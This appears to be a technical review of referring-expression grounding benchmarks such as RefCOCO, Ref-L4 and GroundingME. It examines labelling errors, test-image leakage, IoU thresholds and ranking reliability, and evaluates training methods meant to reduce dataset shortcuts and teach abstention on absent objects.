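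MattNet scored 78.5 overall, 9.1 points higher than CMN's 69.4. It was 11.4 points ahead on Ref-Easy, which added 9.5 points to its overall lead, and 2.7 points behind on Ref-Hard, which reduced the lead by 0.4. CMN's advantage on Ref-Hard may be chance, since two equally good models could easily differ by 3 points on 1,568 items, and MattNet is 5.1 points ahead on Ref-Adv 2020. But Ref-Hard contains the items that most require working out sentence structure, and MattNet had no measurable lead on them, so its higher overall score doesn't show that it is better at this.

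Readers can use the same sum to check published subset scores. For GroundNet it gives 65.05, but the reported total is 65.80, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint.

### Labelling errors

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, checked the validation and test items of the RefCOCO family by hand. They found typos, misplaced boxes, and expressions that fit several objects or none. They removed the flawed items and rescored several models, including CogVLM.

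| Set | Items | Flawed | CogVLM, all items | CogVLM, clean items | CogVLM, flawed items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 21,586 | 14% | 92.44 | 94.58 | 79 |
| RefCOCO+ | 21,373 | 24% | 88.55 | 91.43 | 80 |
| RefCOCOg | 14,498 | 5% | 90.67 | 92.36 | 56 |

The last column can be calculated from the others, because the score on all items is the weighted average of the scores on clean and flawed ones. CogVLM's answer matched the recorded one on about 79% of the flawed items, so a model can score above 86% on RefCOCO even though the audit found errors in 14% of the items.

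Many of those matches don't depend on a shortcut. A typo rarely hides the meaning, and a correct prediction can still overlap a slightly misplaced box by half. But if an expression fits two men equally well, a model that uses only the expression should match the annotator half the time, and anything above that comes from a regularity in the data. The audit doesn't report how many errors of each type it found, so we can't tell how much of the 79% each explanation accounts for. If someone sorted the flawed items by type, the ambiguous ones would make an easy test for shortcuts.

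Annotation errors matter most when scores are high. CogVLM misses 7.6% of RefCOCO's items, and nearly four in ten of those misses (2.9 percentage points) are on flawed items. On RefCOCO+, flawed items account for 43% of its misses. A model that improves on these scores may be learning the annotators' mistakes as well as getting better at the task.

Cleaning did not change the order of the models on any of the three sets, even where two were only 0.3 points apart. But when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the COCO labels behind POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph, the ranking of the models changed considerably. Papers can easily report results on both the original and cleaned versions of a benchmark. *Heuristic-inspired Reasoning Priors Facilitate Data-Efficient Referring Object Detection* (2026) did so for a new training method and still found a gain of 14.26 points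 on a cleaned RefCOCO set when training data was scarce.

### Photographs the model has already seen

Models that train on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg together see many of the test photographs in training. *LocCa* (2024) reports that the combined training sets contain 60.5% of the photographs in testA and 65.1% of those in testB for both RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, and 48.3% of those in the RefCOCOg test set. The paper lists the duplicated images, so anyone training a new model can leave them out.

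COCO's own duplicates are a much smaller problem. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) compared COCO's test images with the rest of the collection and found an overlap of about 1.4% on the looser of its two measures, so nearly all of the overlap in the RefCOCO family comes from pooling the training sets.

Some papers look for leakage by searching for repeated expressions. *GenSeg-R1* did this for a model trained on gRefCOCO, whose training photographs include 634 of the 1,300 in RefCOCOg's validation set. Only 10 of the 2,573 validation expressions appeared word for word in the training data. This is weak evidence against leakage, since a model can remember which object in a photograph the annotators referred to even if the wording is new. *GenSeg-R1* also did a more useful check, scoring the 1,506 expressions on overlapping photographs separately from the 1,067 on new ones, and concluded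 that the overlap does not explain the model's gains.

Removing the duplicated photographs still leaves a model trained on COCO. In the study that introduced GroundingME, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg expressions, with one false expression for every eight true ones. Its score on RefCOCOg's validation set rose from 88.2% to 90.4%. But on the GroundingME items that have a target, which use other photographs, none of the fine-tuned versions scored above 33.0%, compared with 38.8% before fine-tuning.

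Chen, Wei and colleagues built a larger benchmark, Ref-L4, partly to reduce reliance on COCO. It has 45,341 expressions, averaging 24.2 words, which GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted and people checked. It covers 365 categories and takes its extra photographs from the Objects365 dataset. The models they compared scored highest on the COCO part, lower on Objects365 objects whose categories also exist in COCO, and lowest on categories that COCO lacks. Part of this drop must come from harder photographs, because the team chose Objects365 photographs with more than ten categories and twenty objects.

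Ref-L4 is also only partly independent of the RefCOCO family, since 14,186 of its 18,653 objects come from the cleaned RefCOCO sets. Its long expressions can be easy. One describes a pale green eraser with a picture of a bear on it, at the bottom right of the image on a cluttered desk. If there is only one eraser on the desk, a model can find it from the word "eraser" alone.

### The loose overlap threshold

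At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box can count as correct even if it misses a large part of the object. In *Chain-of-Caption*, Pang and Oh (2026) scored two multimodal models on RefCOCO at three thresholds.

| Model | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-8B | 82.30 | 39.76 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.88 | 78.24 | 44.91 |
| NVILA-8B with Chain-of-Caption | 82.98 | 68.40 | 32.50 |

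The two models are 5.6 points apart at the usual threshold and 40.7 apart at the strictest. Chain-of-Caption, in which the model lists objects with their boxes and then checks its own answer, raises NVILA's score by 0.7 points at 0.5 and by 28.6 at 0.7. On RefCOCO+, it lowers the score by 2.2 points at 0.5 and raises it by 27.5 at 0.7. It mainly tightens the boxes, which matters a great deal for a robot gripper but is little evidence that the model understands expressions better.

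An IoU threshold of 0.5 can also count the wrong object as correct. Suppose a table's bounding box is 600 by 300, and a pizza on the table has a 400 by 240 box that lies entirely inside it. If the expression is "the table with the pizza on it" and the model marks the pizza, the IoU is 96,000 / 180,000 = 0.53, which passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7. Claims about shortcuts are best judged with scores at both 0.5 and a stricter threshold of 0.7 or 0.75.

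### Do the benchmarks rank models correctly?

A benchmark with inflated scores could still rank models correctly, which is all someone needs to choose between two of them. Gao and colleagues report scores for six models on the RefCOCO family, Ref-L4 and their own RefBench-PRO. The RefBench-PRO score is the average accuracy over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 on items with a target.

| Model | RefCOCO family, average | Ref-L4 | RefBench-PRO |
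|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B | 90.06 | 90.29 | 61.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.93 | 81.70 | 71.44 |
| CogVLM-Grounding-17B | 88.97 | 81.70 | 57.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.68 | 81.24 | 57.58 |
| Grounding DINO L | 86.59 | 41.75 | 37.58 |
| VLM-R1-3B | 86.23 | 82.56 | 54.41 |

The RefCOCO family and RefBench-PRO rank 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models in the same order. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6 / (6 × 35) = 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. In two of the three reversed pairs, the models score less than half a point apart on the RefCOCO family.

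The standard benchmarks show the order of models much more reliably than the size of the gaps between them. Grounding DINO and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are 0.09 points apart on the RefCOCO family, 20 apart on RefBench-PRO and 39 apart on Ref-L4. Grounding DINO handles short expressions but does poorly on long ones, and the RefCOCO family contains mostly short ones.

Some of this compression arises because models that make few errors can differ by only a few points. In the results of Dong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B leads InternVL-3-14B by 0.7 points on RefCOCO (92.7 to 92.0) and by 6.0 on Ref-Adv 2026 (58.3 to 52.3; the gap is 3.6 without written reasoning). But InternVL makes about 10% more errors than Qwen on RefCOCO and 14% more on Ref-Adv, so the models' relative strength is almost the same on both benchmarks. Error rates are therefore the better comparison when scores are above 90%.

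A small model's score on a standard benchmark can be very misleading. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL-2B at 87.6% on RefCOCO+ testA, which consists of photographs of people. The same model, answering directly, scores 23.5% on the public subset of Ref-Adv 2026, where every target has at least two distractors. Picking at random among the objects of the right category would do about as well.

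Object size can reverse the ranking of two models even when their language skill is the same. In the audit by Chen, Wei and colleagues, ONE-PEACE, fine-tuned on each benchmark, beat Qwen-VL by 3.6 points on RefCOCO and 5.6 on RefCOCO+. On Ref-L4 it scored 70.8%, against 73.8% for the chat version of Qwen-VL. ONE-PEACE was ahead on medium and large objects, but on small ones (under 128 pixels across) it scored 22.2%, against 47.7% for Qwen.

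Harder benchmarks can mislead as well. InternVL-3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B score almost the same on Ref-Adv 2026, at 58.4% and 58.3%, but 21.8% and 66.7% on RefBench-PRO. That 45-point gap looks more like a problem with coordinate formats, which probably also held back Gemini 2.5 Pro there, than a difference in grounding ability. A single hard benchmark is therefore not a safe replacement for the RefCOCO family.

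### Robots and software agents

The best argument for a benchmark is that its scores predict success at the real task. *ManipBench* (2025) tested this for a set of multiple-choice questions about how a robot should handle objects. It compared a selection of models' scores on the questions with their results on seven real manipulation tasks and found a correlation of 0.889. The reported p-value of 0.003 suggests that the comparison covered about eight models. None of the grounding studies here makes the same check for the RefCOCO family, so how well those benchmarks predict a robot's success is unknown.

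RefCOCO scores are probably a weak guide to how well a model follows instructions that require it to infer the object from context. Nearly all RefCOCO expressions are explicit, and *RoboIRGBench* (2026) found that success on explicit robot instructions did not reliably carry over to versions rewritten to require this inference.

Robot benchmarks also need baselines that don't receive the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received only the camera images succeeded in 44.7% of trials on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, and a comparable policy that also received the instruction succeeded in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, the difference could be due to chance. A grounding score could correlate with success on such a benchmark even if neither measures whether the model uses the words.

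For software agents, which click buttons and fill in forms, errors compound over a task. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out that a single grounding error can make an agent stall. If an agent must find ten screen elements in a row and finds each one 93% of the time, it completes 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, of its tasks. A score that looks nearly perfect on single photographs may therefore be far too low for these agents. Screens also look very different from COCO photographs.

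The standard benchmarks test whether a model can find a fairly large, everyday object from a short phrase and write its coordinates in the right format, which many applications need. A ten-point gap between two models trained on similar data usually reflects a real difference in this ability. The benchmarks are also good for detecting when further training has made a model worse at this task. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on twice as many false expressions as true ones, it rejected 97.3% of the false ones in their RefCOCOg-based validation set, but its ordinary RefCOCOg score fell from 88.2% to 83.1%, a drop that a test made up only of false expressions would not have shown.

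### Judging a published claim

A typical claim is that a new model raises the RefCOCOg score from 90% to 92% because it handles relations between objects better. If the whole gain came from Ref-Hard, which makes up 16.3% of the test set, the model's score there would have to rise by about 12 points (2 / 0.163). Asking the researchers for five things would show whether that is plausible.

1. Ask for two blind baselines on the old and new models, one with every expression replaced by "the one" and one with only the category name, such as "the man". On RefCOCOg's validation and test items, a model that ignores the expression can reach at most 3,900 / 7,596, or 51%. If the new model's score with the category name alone also rises by two points, it has probably become better at finding objects or at guessing which one people ask about. If that score stays level while the full score rises, the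 words after the noun are making the difference.

2. Ask for the scores on Ref-Hard and on test photographs that appear in none of the three training sets, with flawed items removed. A gain that exists only on Ref-Easy doesn't support a claim about relations, though the model may be better in other ways. A gain that disappears on unseen photographs points to memory. On Ref-Hard, a difference of less than about three points could be chance.

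3. Ask for the share of swapped pairs, such as the Ref-Adv 2020 expressions and their originals, in which the model gets both halves right. A model that scores 70% on each half can get both right in anywhere from 40% to 70% of pairs. Near 70%, its failures are concentrated in certain photographs, perhaps those with small objects. Near 40%, it finds exactly one of the two objects in about 60% of pairs and almost never misses both, which would fit a preference for one object.

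4. Ask for a no-target test with a prompt that allows "none", next to the model's accuracy on ordinary expressions under the same prompt. gRefCOCO is the usual choice, but it has the same photographs as RefCOCO and, as *AMLRIS* (2026) notes, the same division into training and test data. The rejection items in GroundingME are harder. A model that does well on the first and scores near zero on the second rejects obvious mismatches and accepts near ones. If it rejects nearly everything false and its ordinary accuracy has dropped, it has become too ready to answer "none".

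5. Ask for results on photographs from outside COCO, with both models' scores broken down by object size. The half of InstanceBench that comes from OpenImages is suitable, and so is GroundingME, with one caution. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO supplied the starting boxes for 654 of GroundingME's 804 targets, which could favour a system that chooses among that detector's boxes. If the new model keeps its lead on objects of similar size, the improvement isn't specific to COCO. If the lead vanishes, the next step is aRefCOCO, for which *SaFiRe* (2025) had a multimodal model write 7,050 harder expressions, 12.6 words long on average, for RefCOCO and RefCOCOg test photographs. A lead that holds there and fails on other photographs would mean that the model has become better at language only on the kind of picture it trained on.

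## Training models to rely less on shortcuts

Researchers have tried to make grounding models rely less on shortcuts by changing the training examples, the reward or the network. Several of the largest gains appear on tests made in the same way as the new training data, so they are weak evidence of less reliance on shortcuts. A method works if the model improves on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, without getting worse at ordinary grounding.

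### Mismatched expressions and relational questions

Ordinary training uses only matching triples of a photograph *i*, an expression *e* and the correct box *b*. It lowers the loss ℓ(i, e, b), which is small when the model gives the correct box a high probability. If the word "bike" is enough to find the box, the model can reach a low loss without using the rest of the expression.

In 2020, Akula and colleagues added mismatches to the training of ViLBERT. For each triple, they took another training example (i′, e′, b′) and made two wrong combinations. One pairs the correct box with the other example's expression, and the other pairs the expression with the other example's photograph and box. The loss on the true match should be lower than the loss on either mismatch by at least a margin τ:

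L = F [ℓ(i, e, b) − ℓ(i, e′, b) + τ]₊ + F [ℓ(i, e, b) − ℓ(i′, e, b′) + τ]₊

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. F either adds up the penalties for all mismatches in the batch, the group of examples that the computer processes together, or keeps only the largest. If the match has a loss of 0.4 and the mismatch 0.5, a margin of 0.2 leaves a penalty of 0.1, so training pushes the two further apart. (The paper prints −τ. With a positive margin, that would penalise the model only when a mismatch fitted clearly better than the match, so it is probably a slip.)

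Their other remedy was to train ViLBERT on a second task at the same time, without changing the loss. They used GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and kept only the questions that depend on a relation, such as whether a boy in a red hat is standing next to a yellow bus. The two tasks share most of the network's layers and alternate during training.

| Model | RefCOCOg test | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv 2020 |
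|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 83.63 | 85.93 | 72.00 | 70.90 |
| Mismatches, penalties added up | 83.00 | 85.93 | 70.60 | 72.30 |
| Mismatches, largest penalty only | 82.70 | 86.58 | 70.46 | 73.35 |
| Joint training with questions | 84.30 | 86.23 | 73.79 | 73.92 |

Training on mismatches raised accuracy on Ref-Adv 2020, whose expressions describe a different object from the Ref-Hard originals, by 1.4 or 2.5 points, but lowered accuracy on the originals by about 1.5. In the version that sums the penalties, the two scores add up to 142.9, exactly as they did before. This would happen if the model had merely shifted some of its preference from one object to the other. The method probably did so little because the mismatches came from other examples in the batch. A model can reject "a giraffe eating leaves" as a description of a bike from the noun alone, so it learns nothing about word order.

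Akula and colleagues suggest that the standard score fell because the model gave up biases that the training and test sets share, but the drop itself is uncertain. For the version trained with only the largest penalty, their table gives a standard score of 82.70. The scores on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard imply 83.95, which is higher than ViLBERT's original score, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

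Joint training raised all four scores. The scores on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv 2020 sum to 147.7, so the model must get both versions of an expression right at least about 48% of the time, up from a minimum of 43%. Joint training requires a second annotated dataset and more training, but no extra computation when the model is used. The improvement is modest, since the model still scores 12.4 points lower on Ref-Hard than on Ref-Easy.

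### Weakening the link between words and places

Huang and colleagues, who had noticed their model placing sheep near the middle of the image, tried to remove such habits with the Referring Expression Deconfounder (RED). RED estimates a stand-in for the hidden cause in their causal graph, such as photographers' preferences, from the expressions alone:

1. Train a small network to compress each expression into a short code and rebuild it from the code.
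2. Sort the codes of all training expressions into ten clusters and keep the centre of each.
3. For each new expression, compute ten versions of its representation, each weighted by how its parts relate to one of the centres.
4. Average the ten versions with equal weights and give the result to the grounding model in place of the original.

The averaging is meant to stop the model from treating "sheep" as a sign of one particular kind of photograph, but it probably cannot, because the code depends only on the expression. "The sheep on the left" gets the same code in a close-up and in a wide view, so the method cannot tell the two apart. Huang and colleagues concede that recovering a hidden cause in this way is generally an ill-posed problem.

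RED adds little running time, raising the time per photograph from 24.56 to 26.53 milliseconds. It improved a weak 2019 model by 6.3 points on the RefCOCOg test set, from 60.36 to 66.64, but improved a stronger model, LBYL, by only 0.3 on RefCOCO testA. RED also requires a frozen language component. Adding one to a third model, MCN, lowered its RefCOCO validation score from 80.08 to 78.93, and RED then raised it only to 79.23.

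Gains like these can't show that a bias is gone, because the benchmarks that measured them share the bias. Suppose a model works out 60% of the expressions properly and chooses the usual location for the rest, which is right half the time. It scores 80%. If a remedy removes only this habit, so that the model's guesses are right a quarter of the time, the score falls to 70%. A higher score therefore means either that the model has become better at something else or that it had been choosing the usual location despite good evidence against it. The second case would be a real removal of bias, but the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two.

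The direct evidence for RED is two example photographs in which it corrected a misplaced box, shown beside two in which it failed. A proper check would need no new data, only a split of the test items by whether the target lies near the average training box for its noun. If RED weakened the habit, it should improve mostly on targets in unusual places, and improve little or even do worse on targets in the usual place. If RED only improves how the model encodes language, both groups should improve. Replacing the ten centres with random vectors would also help, since the extra layer of weighting might be useful whatever it contains.

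The same doubt applies to a newer design by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BARE*, which adds three modules to BEiT-3, a network that processes words and image together. One module is meant to weaken phrases that are very common in the data, such as "a man in". For each word's representation H, it computes

new representation = r × H − λ × b × l

and blends the result with the original. The weights r and b, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the word to keep and how much of a shared vector *l* to subtract, while λ scales the subtraction. The idea is that *l* will come to hold the frequent patterns. But nothing in the training objective tells the network that *l* stands for a bias. The team trains it to place boxes correctly and to match text with image regions on ordinary grounding data. If "a man in" helps to predict the box there, training has no reason to remove it.

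BARE's base version scores 83.17% on the RefCOCOg test set, against 80.51% for SimVG, a comparable earlier model, and it updates only 1.7% of its parameters in training. Without the weight b, its score drops by 0.95 points, or about 90 expressions. This drop shows that the module helps on RefCOCOg, but many of those shortcuts still lead to correct answers there, so it doesn't confirm that the module suppresses shortcuts, as Li and colleagues conclude. The paper tests BARE only on five standard benchmarks, so BARE's resistance to shortcuts is unknown.

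### Training on altered pairs

A more direct method is to build training data in which the shortcut fails. The HalluSegBench team, Li and colleagues, did this with 1,934 training pairs made in the same way as their test pairs, such as a picture I of a blue bus and its edited version I′ with a yellow taxi. RobustSeg, their segmentation model, trains on all four combinations of picture and expression:

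L = [ℓ(I, "blue bus", bus mask) + ℓ(I′, "yellow taxi", taxi mask)] + λ × [ℓ(I, "yellow taxi", no mask) + ℓ(I′, "blue bus", no mask)]

Each ℓ combines the error in the mask with the error in the written answer. For the last two terms, the correct answer is that no such object exists. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for marking an object that isn't there. Each picture appears once with a matching expression and once with a wrong one, and each expression appears once with a matching picture and once with a wrong one, so the model can't tell from the picture or the words alone whether to mark anything.

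The results below use the Confusion Mask Score, in which lower is better. SESAME's training had included false expressions but no edited pictures.

| Test pairs | SESAME | RobustSeg | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, wrong words | 0.198 | 0.106 | 46% |
| RefCOCO, object replaced | 0.430 | 0.405 | 6% |
| Indirect questions, wrong words | 0.300 | 0.154 | 49% |
| Indirect questions, object replaced | 0.487 | 0.399 | 18% |

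The paper's reported 30% drop in hallucinations matches the average of the four reductions. But the gain is smallest when the object changes and the surroundings stay the same, which is the test a model relying on context should fail. On the indirect questions, an older model, GLaMM, already scored 0.402 with the object replaced, about the same as RobustSeg. So training on edited pictures mostly taught the model to reject wrong words, which SESAME could already do fairly well.

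The training doesn't seem to have reduced RobustSeg's accuracy on ordinary segmentation. On the RefCOCO pairs, its IoU with the correct object is on average 0.61 higher than its IoU under the wrong words, so its average IoU with the correct object must be at least 0.61. The gap is at most 0.46 for the other models tested.

Li and colleagues also tested RobustSeg on FP-RefCOCO, which mixes true and false expressions for unedited photographs. It judged correctly whether the object was present 83.4% of the time, against 79.8% for SESAME, and its segmentation score rose from 57.9 to 59.6. This evidence is useful because the team didn't build the test, but the test changes only the words. Nobody has reported whether RobustSeg notices replaced objects in pictures altered with a different editor.

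The four-way design may leave a new shortcut open because the new expressions are machine-written. A model that could recognise both edited pictures and machine-written phrases could mark something when the picture and phrase are both original or both new, and otherwise mark nothing. It would be right for all four combinations without recognising a bus or a taxi. Regenerating the bus in its own outline would again be a useful control, because the original phrase "blue bus" would then be correct for an edited picture and the shortcut would fail.

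### Training to abstain

A model that always marks something can be trained on expressions that match nothing, but it learns to answer "none" far more easily than it learns to draw a correct box. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 items from FineCops-Ref, half of which had no target.

| Training method | Real targets found | Absent targets refused |
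|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 30.1% | 95.4% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 60.9% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Refusal-calibrated GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% |

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones with a higher reward than the group's average more likely. This works badly at first when the target is absent from the image, because the model always draws a box. Every answer then gets zero reward, so there is no better one to reinforce.

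The calibrated version makes three changes. If none of the model's answers to an absent target is a refusal, it forces the model to write one. To discourage refusals when the target is present, it scores a good box 1, a bad box 0 and a refusal −1. It also halves the influence of items without a target. Raising that influence makes the model refuse more absent targets but find fewer real ones. After the first stage of training, the model found 73.6% of real targets and refused 19.6% of absent ones at a fifth of full influence, compared with 60.9% and 74.5% at full influence.

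A second stage rewards the model when its explanation for refusing contains both the altered detail and the true one. This stage added 1.6 points on absent targets and 0.6 on real ones. A model could earn the reward by learning a set phrase, but human raters judged the rewarded model's explanations more faithful to the picture than the supervised model's (3.71 against 2.90 out of 5).

The paper reports how many real targets the trained models find, but not how many they refuse. The calibrated model fails to find 30.4% of real targets, so it refuses at most that share. If its boxes are otherwise as good as before, it refuses at least 4%, the drop in accuracy. The rate could be well above 4%, because refusing a target that the model would have missed anyway doesn't lower accuracy. The supervised model fails to find 69.9%, so it may be refusing most real targets.

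Yang and colleagues rank the methods by overall accuracy and argue that a higher value makes a model strictly better. But the ranking depends on the mix in their test, which has three real targets for every absent one. If more than about 40% of requests named something absent, ordinary GRPO would do better than the calibrated version. If fewer than about 7% did, the untrained model would be best. Someone choosing a model for a robot or a photo editor should first estimate how often requests will name something absent.

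The calibrated model's ability to refuse transferred to gRefCOCO's validation set, which has different photographs and human-written false expressions. It refused 71.5% of the no-target expressions there, up from 6.4% before training. The supervised model refused 95.4% on FineCops-Ref but only 12.8% on gRefCOCO. It had apparently learned to respond to something particular to FineCops-Ref, perhaps the style of its expressions, rather than to a mismatch between words and picture. Testing only on FineCops-Ref would have made this new shortcut look like success in refusing.

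In the GroundingME paper, Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on five mixtures of 30,000 RefCOCOg expressions, some true and some altered to be false.

| False to true expressions in training | RefCOCOg, real targets found | RefCOCOg, false expressions refused | GroundingME, real targets found (calculated) | GroundingME, false descriptions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
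| No fine-tuning | 88.2% | 30.5% | 38.8% | 0% |
| 1 to 8 | 90.4% | 83.5% | 32.8% | 3.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 32.9% | 11.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 83.1% | 97.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

When its training data contained the most false expressions, the model lost a third of its accuracy on GroundingME's real targets, and its overall score on the benchmark fell from 31.0% to 26.0%.

Refusing too much doesn't explain all of that loss. When one in nine training expressions was false, the model rarely refused anything on GroundingME's rejection items, yet its accuracy on real targets still fell six points. Most of that drop was on tiny or partly hidden objects, where accuracy fell from 36.0% to 24.3%. Fine-tuning on RefCOCOg's large objects is a likelier cause than wrong refusals. Accuracy on real targets fell further, from 32.8% to 25.5%, as the share of false expressions grew, so wrong refusals probably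 explain much of this second drop. The published results don't count wrong refusals here either. On RefCOCOg, the model trained on the most false expressions can have refused at most 16.9% of the real targets.

### Changing only the expressions

In most of these studies, the repaired model differs from the original in several ways at once. Li and colleagues, who built InstanceBench, ran a more controlled experiment. They took 1,980 target objects in 930 COCO photographs and trained the same models on them with three sets of expressions. One set came from the RefCOCO family, one came from InstanceBench and can't be solved without a particular kind of reasoning, and one was half of each. The photographs, masks, number of examples, starting weights and training steps were identical, and the team repeated every run with three random seeds.

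The figures are the share of objects that a model outlined well (an IoU of at least 0.7) from both of two expressions that used different clues, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Training expressions | LAVT | DETRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.77 ± 0.54 | 29.52 ± 0.33 |
| Half and half | 18.68 ± 1.91 | 32.07 ± 0.27 |
| Requiring particular reasoning | 20.84 ± 0.33 | 31.27 ± 1.50 |

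LAVT, a segmentation model from 2022, gained 7.07 points. DETRIS, from 2025, gained 2.55 with the half-and-half mixture and slightly less with the new expressions alone, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The photographs, masks and training length didn't change, so they can't explain the gains. Both models also got better at choosing the right object, regardless of how well they outlined it. LAVT chose the right object from every one of its expressions for 33.5% of objects, up from 26.0%.

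One explanation is that a model can succeed on the original expressions by matching a noun and a colour, but not on the new ones. But the test expressions came from the same pipeline as the new training ones, so part of the gain may be familiarity with how these expressions are written. Testing the retrained models on Ref-Adv 2020, whose expressions crowdworkers wrote, would help to separate the two explanations. The study also gives no RefCOCO scores for the retrained models, so it is unknown whether they do worse on ordinary expressions. LAVT still fails on at least one of the two expressions for nearly four objects in five.

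### Checking a remedy

The first step in testing a remedy is to train a control, and the InstanceBench experiment is a good example. The control should be the original model, trained with the same number of extra examples and steps but without the remedy. This matters because in GroundingME's results, a comparison with the untouched model alone would have made abstention look responsible for a loss that seems to come largely from fine-tuning on RefCOCOg.

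The test set should come from another team or be built by another method, and it should contain items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For a model trained to abstain on FineCops-Ref, gRefCOCO is a reasonable first test and GroundingME's rejection items are a harder one. For a model trained on pictures that one editor altered, the test should use a different editor and include objects that the editor redrew without changing them. Researchers can also hold out one way of making false expressions. For example, a model trained only on altered colours and objects should still refuse an expression with an altered relation.

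The ordinary score should stay about the same after training, with real targets that the model wrongly refused counted separately from those it located incorrectly. If the score drops, the total alone doesn't show why, so it helps to check which examples the model lost. For example, a model might lose two points on RefCOCOg after being trained against choosing objects from the image alone. If the losses are mostly on objects that an image-only model also picks, the training may have removed lucky guesses, as intended. If they are spread evenly, the model has probably become worse at grounding.

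Finally, the new training data needs to be checked with the blind tests that exposed the old shortcut. Before training a large model, a researcher can train one small classifier to predict whether an expression is true from the text alone, and another to predict it from the picture alone. Both should do no better than chance. A third classifier should receive only two facts: whether the picture is edited and whether a machine wrote the expression. If those two facts together determine whether each expression in RobustSeg's pairs is true, the third classifier would be right every time, even though the other two might do no better than chance.
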